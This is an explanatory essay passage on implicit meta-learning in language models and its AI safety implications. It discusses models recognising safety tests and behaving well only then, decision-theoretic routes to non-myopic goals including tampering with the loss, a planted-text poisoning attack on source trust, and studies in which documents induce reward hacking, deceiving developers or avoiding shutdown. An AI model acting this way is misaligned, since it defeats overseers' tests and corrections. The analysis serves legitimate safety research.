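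The test needs many new facts because the effect may be small. With 1,000 unrelated facts per site and accuracy near 50%, the difference between two sites has a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points, so a true gap of five points would be barely detectable. With 4,000 facts per site, it falls to about 1.1 points. Using the same documents under both names should reduce the standard error further.

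The researchers would also need to ask some questions with a site's name in the prompt. The model might rely on the accurate site when the prompt names it, but absorb new documents from both sites equally. That null result would be informative, because the model would have learned the sites' track records without showing implicit meta-learning. If the model also ignored the names in the prompt, Stage 1 might have failed to teach it which site to trust.

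Using real names such as Wikipedia and 4chan would make sense only after this. The researchers can't randomise these names' reputations, which come from pre-training, but they can still put each name on the same new document and compare what the model learns.

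## What the finding could mean for AI safety

A developer who watched only the training losses in Stage 2 would not see that the model relies more on the reliably tagged definitions. Krasheninnikov and colleagues consider this relevant to safety because developers need to predict what a model will know and do. They apply the concern to a model's knowledge of itself, its principles of reasoning, its exposure to misinformation and the choice of its training data. They make all four arguments cautiously, and their experiments do not test any of them directly.

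### Facts about the model itself

Situational awareness is a model's knowledge of what it is and how people train, test and monitor it. A model that recognised a safety test could behave well only during the test, and developers would then learn little from the result about its behaviour in use.

Krasheninnikov and his coauthors think implicit meta-learning is a plausible way for models to come to believe true facts about the world, including facts about models like themselves. Their argument has roughly these steps:

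1. Training data contain accurate descriptions of language models, for example of how developers train them.
2. Many of these descriptions carry marks that the model has learned to associate with useful text.
3. The model absorbs new text with such marks more strongly.
4. The model applies what it has absorbed to itself, even when the prompt doesn't mention it.

The conclusion is that a model may learn a lot about its own situation although nobody set out to teach it.

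The alias experiments support only the third premise, and only for artificial tags. They show that a model absorbs more from a source with a good record than from one with a bad record, but not that it absorbs more from a source with a good record than from an unknown one. The first premise is true, since papers, news articles and technical documentation describe language models at length. Nobody seems to have tested the second.

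The fourth premise requires more of a model than the experiments did. A test question about xyz contains the string "xyz", which also appears in the definition. A text about language models in general doesn't identify the model answering a question, so the model has to infer that the text applies to it. In Berglund and colleagues' experiments, GPT-3 could imitate a chatbot it knew only from descriptions, but its prompt indicated which chatbot to imitate.

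A sceptic can also accept the conclusion but deny that implicit meta-learning has much to do with it. Facts about language models appear in many documents, and a model needs them to predict those documents well. Developers also tell models directly what they are. Measuring what implicit meta-learning adds would require training a model on the same text about AI under a reliable label and under a neutral one, then comparing how much it learned. No one appears to have done this, and in the two-stage alias experiment the new tag did better than the reliable one on entity attribution.

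The contribution could be larger for rare facts. A model will probably learn a fact that appears in ten thousand documents, whatever their sources, but only one technical report may describe how a particular company monitors its models. If a model learned more from technical reports, it might retain that description even if it would have forgotten the same sentence from an anonymous post. This case should worry developers most, but the experiments provide little evidence about it because the models saw each new definition ten times.

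### Functional decision theory

Krasheninnikov and colleagues also suggest that models could come to follow principles of reasoning just by training on texts that describe those principles. They are concerned about functional decision theory in particular, for which they cite Levinstein and Soares's *Cheating Death in Damascus* (*The Journal of Philosophy*, 2020).

A decision theory is a rule for choosing an action based on one's beliefs and wants. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) illustrates the theory it proposes with a woman and her psychological twin, who reasons exactly as she does. They sit in separate rooms, and each must cooperate or defect. The table shows what the woman receives.

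| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| She cooperates | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| She defects | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Under causal decision theory, one of the two standard theories, she should consider what her act will cause. Her act can't affect her twin, and defecting earns her an extra $1,000 whatever the twin does, so she defects. The twin reasons the same way, and each of them leaves with $1,000.

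Functional decision theory treats her decision as the output of a mathematical function that both twins compute. She asks which output would have the best results. Since the function gives both twins the same answer, she is choosing between $1,000,000 and $1,000, and she cooperates.

Evidential decision theory, the other standard theory, also recommends cooperation, because cooperating is evidence that the twin is cooperating too. It disagrees with functional decision theory in an imaginary world where smoking doesn't cause cancer, but a lesion causes both cancer and a love of smoking. An evidential reasoner who would enjoy smoking refrains, because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion. A functional reasoner smokes, because the lesion doesn't compute or predict her decision. So functional decision theory recommends cooperation only where another decision depends on the same function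 as one's own. Copies of a language model fit this description unusually well, because copies with the same parameters perform the same calculation.

### From a myopic objective to long-term aims

A training objective is myopic if it counts only immediate results. The usual loss for language models measures how well the model predicts each next token and doesn't reward it for making later texts easier to predict. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, developers often train a system to choose actions for their effects many steps later.

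Krasheninnikov and colleagues argue that a system with a myopic objective might still pursue long-term goals if it adopted functional decision theory, since it would then cooperate with its own future copies. For example, it might give up accuracy on the current example to make future examples more predictable. They made this argument in the main text of the October 2023 preprint and moved it to an appendix in the ICML version.

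| Step in the argument | Support from the alias experiments |
|---|---|
| The model absorbs texts that recommend functional decision theory | Indirect: models absorb definitions of aliases |
| It follows the theory in producing its own outputs | None |
| It regards its future copies as computing the same function | None |
| Its outputs affect what those copies will have to predict | None; this depends on how people use the model |
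| It predicts less accurately now so that later examples become easier | None |

The researchers give a recommender that manipulates its users as an example of the result in present systems. They suggest that an arbitrarily capable system might seize control of the loss function, citing an argument by Cohen, Hutter and Osborne that non-myopic agents will try to tamper with their reward.

The fourth step fails in ordinary pre-training. The training texts come from a fixed collection, so the model's predictions cannot change what it has to predict later. The step becomes realistic when a system learns from people who have seen its outputs, as recommender systems do.

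The argument also requires the model to have low future loss as a goal, a premise the researchers don't spell out. Functional decision theory specifies how an agent should pursue its goals but not what those goals are, so a model that followed it perfectly would sacrifice accuracy now for lower loss later only if it had that goal. Training a model to have low loss doesn't establish that it has low loss as a goal.

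### Tests of hidden incentives

The trade-off between present accuracy and later predictability comes from *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020). Krueger and Maharaj later worked on the alias paper. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change that a learning system causes in its own future data. A recommender, for instance, can raise its accuracy by predicting clicks better or by making its users more predictable. The researchers call an incentive hidden if the system doesn't act on it.

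In one test, a program predicts two random numbers at every step. Both average zero, so the best prediction for each is 0. One has a variance of 1 and the other a variance of $\sigma^2$. If the program predicts more than 0.5 for the number with variance 1, the other number has no variance at the next step and becomes perfectly predictable. Predicting $c$ for the number with variance 1 gives an expected squared error of

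$$\mathbb{E}[(y - c)^2] = 1 + c^2.$$

A program that always predicts 0 for both numbers has a total expected error of $1 + \sigma^2$ per step. For a program that predicts just over 0.5, the error is about 1.25 once the trick takes effect. So over many steps, the deliberately worse prediction gives a lower total error whenever $\sigma^2$ exceeds 0.25, but a myopic program should keep predicting 0.

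The other test is a prisoner's dilemma against one's own previous choice. The reward at step $t$ is

$$R_t = \mathbf{1}[a_{t-1} = C] - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}[a_t = C] - \tfrac{1}{2},$$

where $C$ means "cooperate" and $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. Cooperating costs half a point now and earns one point at the next step. Constant cooperation therefore averages 0 and constant defection −0.5. The researchers set the program to value only its present reward, so here defection is the intended behaviour and cooperation reveals concern for the future.

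Programs trained by ordinary methods, including SGD, almost always passed. Many failed when the researchers added population-based training, an explicit form of meta-learning. This method trains several programs at once and periodically replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best fifth. Programs that had given up some early performance for later gains were performing better by the time of the comparison, so the method kept and copied them.

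Some programs failed even when the comparison came after every step, which left no time for a sacrifice to bring a later reward. Krueger and colleagues suspected that this happened because a program that cooperates now probably cooperated a moment ago, and so tends to receive a higher reward. To check this, they tried Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from past rewards, without any meta-learning. In three of five runs, the program kept cooperating about 80–90% of the time. This behavior, which the program learned without any text about decision theory, resembles evidential decision theory more than functional decision theory, because the program treats its own cooperation as evidence of a higher reward.

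The researchers then simulated a news recommender whose suggestions changed users' interests and their loyalty to the service. Over 20 trials, population-based training improved accuracy sooner but also changed users' interests faster and further. The extra change appeared only in recommenders that were more than 60% accurate. Some change was inevitable because the researchers had built it into the simulation. As a remedy, they moved programs between copies of the environment, so that one program's sacrifice benefited another. This brought behaviour in the two simple tests close to normal in most settings, but it didn't work well for the recommender.

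These results show that a myopic objective doesn't guarantee myopic behaviour, but they don't show that implicit meta-learning would cause non-myopic behaviour. Population-based training compares programs by their later performance and copies the winners, whereas nothing in Stage 1 selects a model for how well it does later. Plain SGD, the method closest to how language models are trained, passed the test. If a language model deliberately made a worse prediction, it would raise its loss on the current text, and the next update would discourage that behaviour.

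### Knowing a principle and following it

The step from absorbing a theory to acting on it is the hardest to defend. After Stage 2, a model can use "bgn Darwin" to answer that bgn was a scientist. A model that had absorbed functional decision theory in the same sense could explain that the theory recommends cooperating with a twin. It could presumably explain causal decision theory too, since its training data describe both. Following one of them means making different decisions when nobody has asked about decision theory, and the alias experiments contain no decisions.

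It is also unclear how a source of principles would be shown to be reliable. Other texts can confirm that xyz lived in Egypt, but a statement about how one ought to choose can't be checked as straightforwardly.

Authority doesn't settle the matter either. *The Journal of Philosophy* published Levinstein and Soares's defence of functional decision theory, but *On Functional Decision Theory* gives a referee of Yudkowsky and Soares's paper's reasons for thinking the theory is wrong and explains why it struggles to gain acceptance in academic philosophy. A model that absorbed academic philosophy more strongly would absorb the objections as well as the theory.

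Training on descriptions of behaviour can change how a model behaves, so knowing and doing aren't entirely separate. But a description of what AI systems do under pressure is much closer to a concrete action than an abstract theory of choice is. Krasheninnikov and colleagues treat the argument as a reason to understand implicit meta-learning well enough to rule out or prevent such scenarios. That is a reasonable case for research, but it gives little reason to expect the scenario to happen.

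### Misinformation and planted text

If a model learns to respond differently to different sources, this could protect it from false text or make it easier to deceive. Krasheninnikov and colleagues consider misinformation and data poisoning (planting harmful text in training data) in their impact statement, and the tag experiment shows how both could work.

A developer could reduce the damage from false claims in unchecked documents by putting a special tag on documents that people had checked. Earlier training would teach the model that tagged documents agree with other reliable text, and the model would then absorb new tagged documents more strongly than untagged ones.

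The experiments support the idea that tags can protect a model from sources with a known bad record. But someone who plants false text will avoid such a source and use an unknown one. The new tag is the closest equivalent to an unknown source in the experiments. Its results compared with the reliable tag were mixed, so it is unclear whether tags would also protect a model from unknown sources.

A developer could try to close this gap by showing the model many untagged documents with errors. If this worked, the model would learn less from all untagged text, probably including most of what the developer wanted it to learn. The developer would also have to delete copies of the tag from text collected online, because anyone could add it to a false document.

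The danger comes from Stage 1 treating a definition as true, and therefore reliable, simply because it agrees with other training texts. If the researchers had written answers about xyz that fitted Socrates, "xyz Socrates" would have been the true definition.

Suppose a company runs a website promoting a worthless supplement and plants forum questions, customer reviews and news items elsewhere that take the site's claims for granted. If little else in the training data mentions the supplement, the site's claims will fit the other texts, much as "xyz Cleopatra" fits the answers "queen" and "Egypt". A model trained on this data might then absorb the site's next claim more readily, even though the company has planted nothing to support that claim.

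An attacker could publish accurate text first, so that models learn to treat the source as reliable, and add false claims later. When 95% of the definitions with the reliable tag were true, models still absorbed the false ones more than they absorbed true definitions with the unreliable tag.

Both attacks would be harder against a real model. In Stage 1, text about aliases made up most of the training data, and the model trained on it repeatedly. Planted text would be a tiny share of a pre-training dataset, which would also contain many accurate documents about most subjects. No experiment shows how much text an attacker would need.

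Even without an attacker, a source that repeats common prejudices may look reliable to a model because other texts express the same prejudices. Krasheninnikov and his coauthors single out biases that are "regrettably common or even dominant in society". If models learn a source's reliability from its agreement with other texts, they could learn to treat a source as unreliable when it correctly contradicts a widespread error.

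### Training on documents about AI behaviour

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 test whether text about AI systems changes how models behave. The question is relevant to situational awareness and to whether models follow principles they can state.

*Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, by Hu, Wright and colleagues, reports work at Anthropic on reward hacking, which means earning a high score by exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task properly. The researchers trained models on documents that discussed Claude's tendency to reward hack but didn't demonstrate it. This training could make reward hacking more or less common. They ask readers to treat the results as preliminary.

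Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger experiment in *Alignment Pretraining*, varying the text from the start of pre-training. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens each. One model trained on ordinary text, and another on text with most discussion of AI filtered out. Two more trained on the ordinary text plus invented documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems faced high-stakes choices. In one model's documents the AI chose the misaligned action, such as deceiving its developers or avoiding shutdown, and in the other's it chose the aligned one.

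The researchers then gave each model 4,174 scenarios with one aligned and one misaligned option. They had written matching documents for the 2,671 scenarios that came from articles and similar sources, but not for the 1,503 that came from textbooks. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned option before any further training.

| Training data | Scenarios from articles | Scenarios from textbooks |
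|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Added documents about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Added documents about aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

The documents about aligned AI had by far the largest effect, and it carried over to the textbook scenarios. The evidence that bad examples do harm is weaker. Random guessing would give 50%, so the scores of 45% and 51% could largely mean that the models had no clear preference. The documents about misaligned AI also made no difference to the textbook scenarios.

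Tice and colleagues next gave all four models the same post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. When told in a system prompt to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on aligned examples chose the misaligned option 9% of the time on the article scenarios, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. The model trained on misaligned examples now did better than the ordinary one. The researchers suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to correct in post-training.

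Adding the documents with aligned examples only in the last 1% of base training worked nearly as well as including them throughout. After post-training, models that saw them late chose the misaligned option 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for models that saw them throughout. Average scores on seven capability tests fell by two to four percentage points.

These results come from small models choosing between two written options, and pre-training was too expensive for the researchers to repeat the runs with different random seeds. They also didn't test the reasoning-focused training that leading developers now use. That omission matters because such effects may not survive later training. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) cites work in which they persisted through reinforcement learning and other work in which they tended to disappear after training for reasoning.

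Results also differ for emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour starts to misbehave more widely. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which documents broke the association between reward hacking and bad behaviour in general, and the wider misbehaviour disappeared. Tice and colleagues found that their documents about aligned AI didn't prevent emergent misalignment. The results might differ because the documents in the 2025 study addressed the specific association that causes the problem.

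These studies make it likely that descriptions of AI behaviour can affect a model's own behaviour, at least in simple tests, but none of them isolates implicit meta-learning. Tice and colleagues cite the alias paper for the broader idea of out-of-context learning, and they vary the number of documents about AI and their content. A model could learn from many stories about well-behaved assistants regardless of their source. To isolate the effect, researchers could adapt the two-stage test on natural data and compare the models' choices instead of their factual answers.

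### Leaving information out of the training data

Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggest that implicit meta-learning might be a reason to remove some material from training data. They give two examples, information that would especially help malicious actors and information about how people might evaluate and monitor models. The argument runs as follows:

1. Models can absorb and use information from training documents in ways that the training loss doesn't reward.
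2. Some information would make a model more dangerous if it used it.
3. Developers can find and remove that information at an acceptable cost.

If all three premises hold, developers should remove it. The alias experiments support the first. The second is easy to accept for weapons instructions, but for details of monitoring it depends on whether the model would try to evade the monitoring. Whether the third holds depends on the material.

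Ordinary learning is already most of the reason to remove dangerous material from training data, since a model that learns dangerous facts in the usual way is just as dangerous as one that learns them through implicit meta-learning. With implicit meta-learning, the number of documents would also be a poor guide to how much a model absorbs. A filter that removed 99% of the descriptions of a safety test might miss the most influential one, in a very reliable source. Developers would be especially reluctant to remove such sources.

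Tice and colleagues' filtered model gives some idea of the drawbacks of a broad filter. Their blocklist flagged 9.30% of the pre-training data and 7.88% of the data for the last part of base training. Filtering barely lowered the model's average score on the capability tests, from 0.49 to 0.48, but these tests don't measure how well it could discuss AI. Filtering also reduced misaligned choices much less than adding good examples did. The researchers point out that the filtered model was trained on almost no examples of AI systems in high-stakes situations and probably had little information about why some actions would be harmful.

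Deleting every explicit statement of a fact can also fail, because a model may still infer the fact from other information. GPT-3.5 used distances to other cities to infer that a codename stood for Paris. A model with web search could also look up what its developers removed.

Drawing on Hu and colleagues' results, the Effective Altruism Forum post *consider keeping your threat models private* argues that publishing descriptions of how AI could cause harm may make that harm more likely. It suggests that researchers consider keeping such descriptions private so that they don't end up in training data. However, other researchers then couldn't criticise the descriptions or use them to design safeguards.

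Tice and colleagues' results give little support to withholding such descriptions in general. Their documents about misaligned AI had a small effect at most, and that effect didn't survive post-training when the documents appeared throughout base training. In some variants that received the documents only late, however, the increase in misaligned choices persisted. The case is stronger for leaving out specifics, such as the questions in a safety test or the method for monitoring a model's written reasoning, because good examples can make a model less inclined to cheat on a test but can't remove its knowledge of the test. Tice and colleagues also name such specifics as a possible exception.
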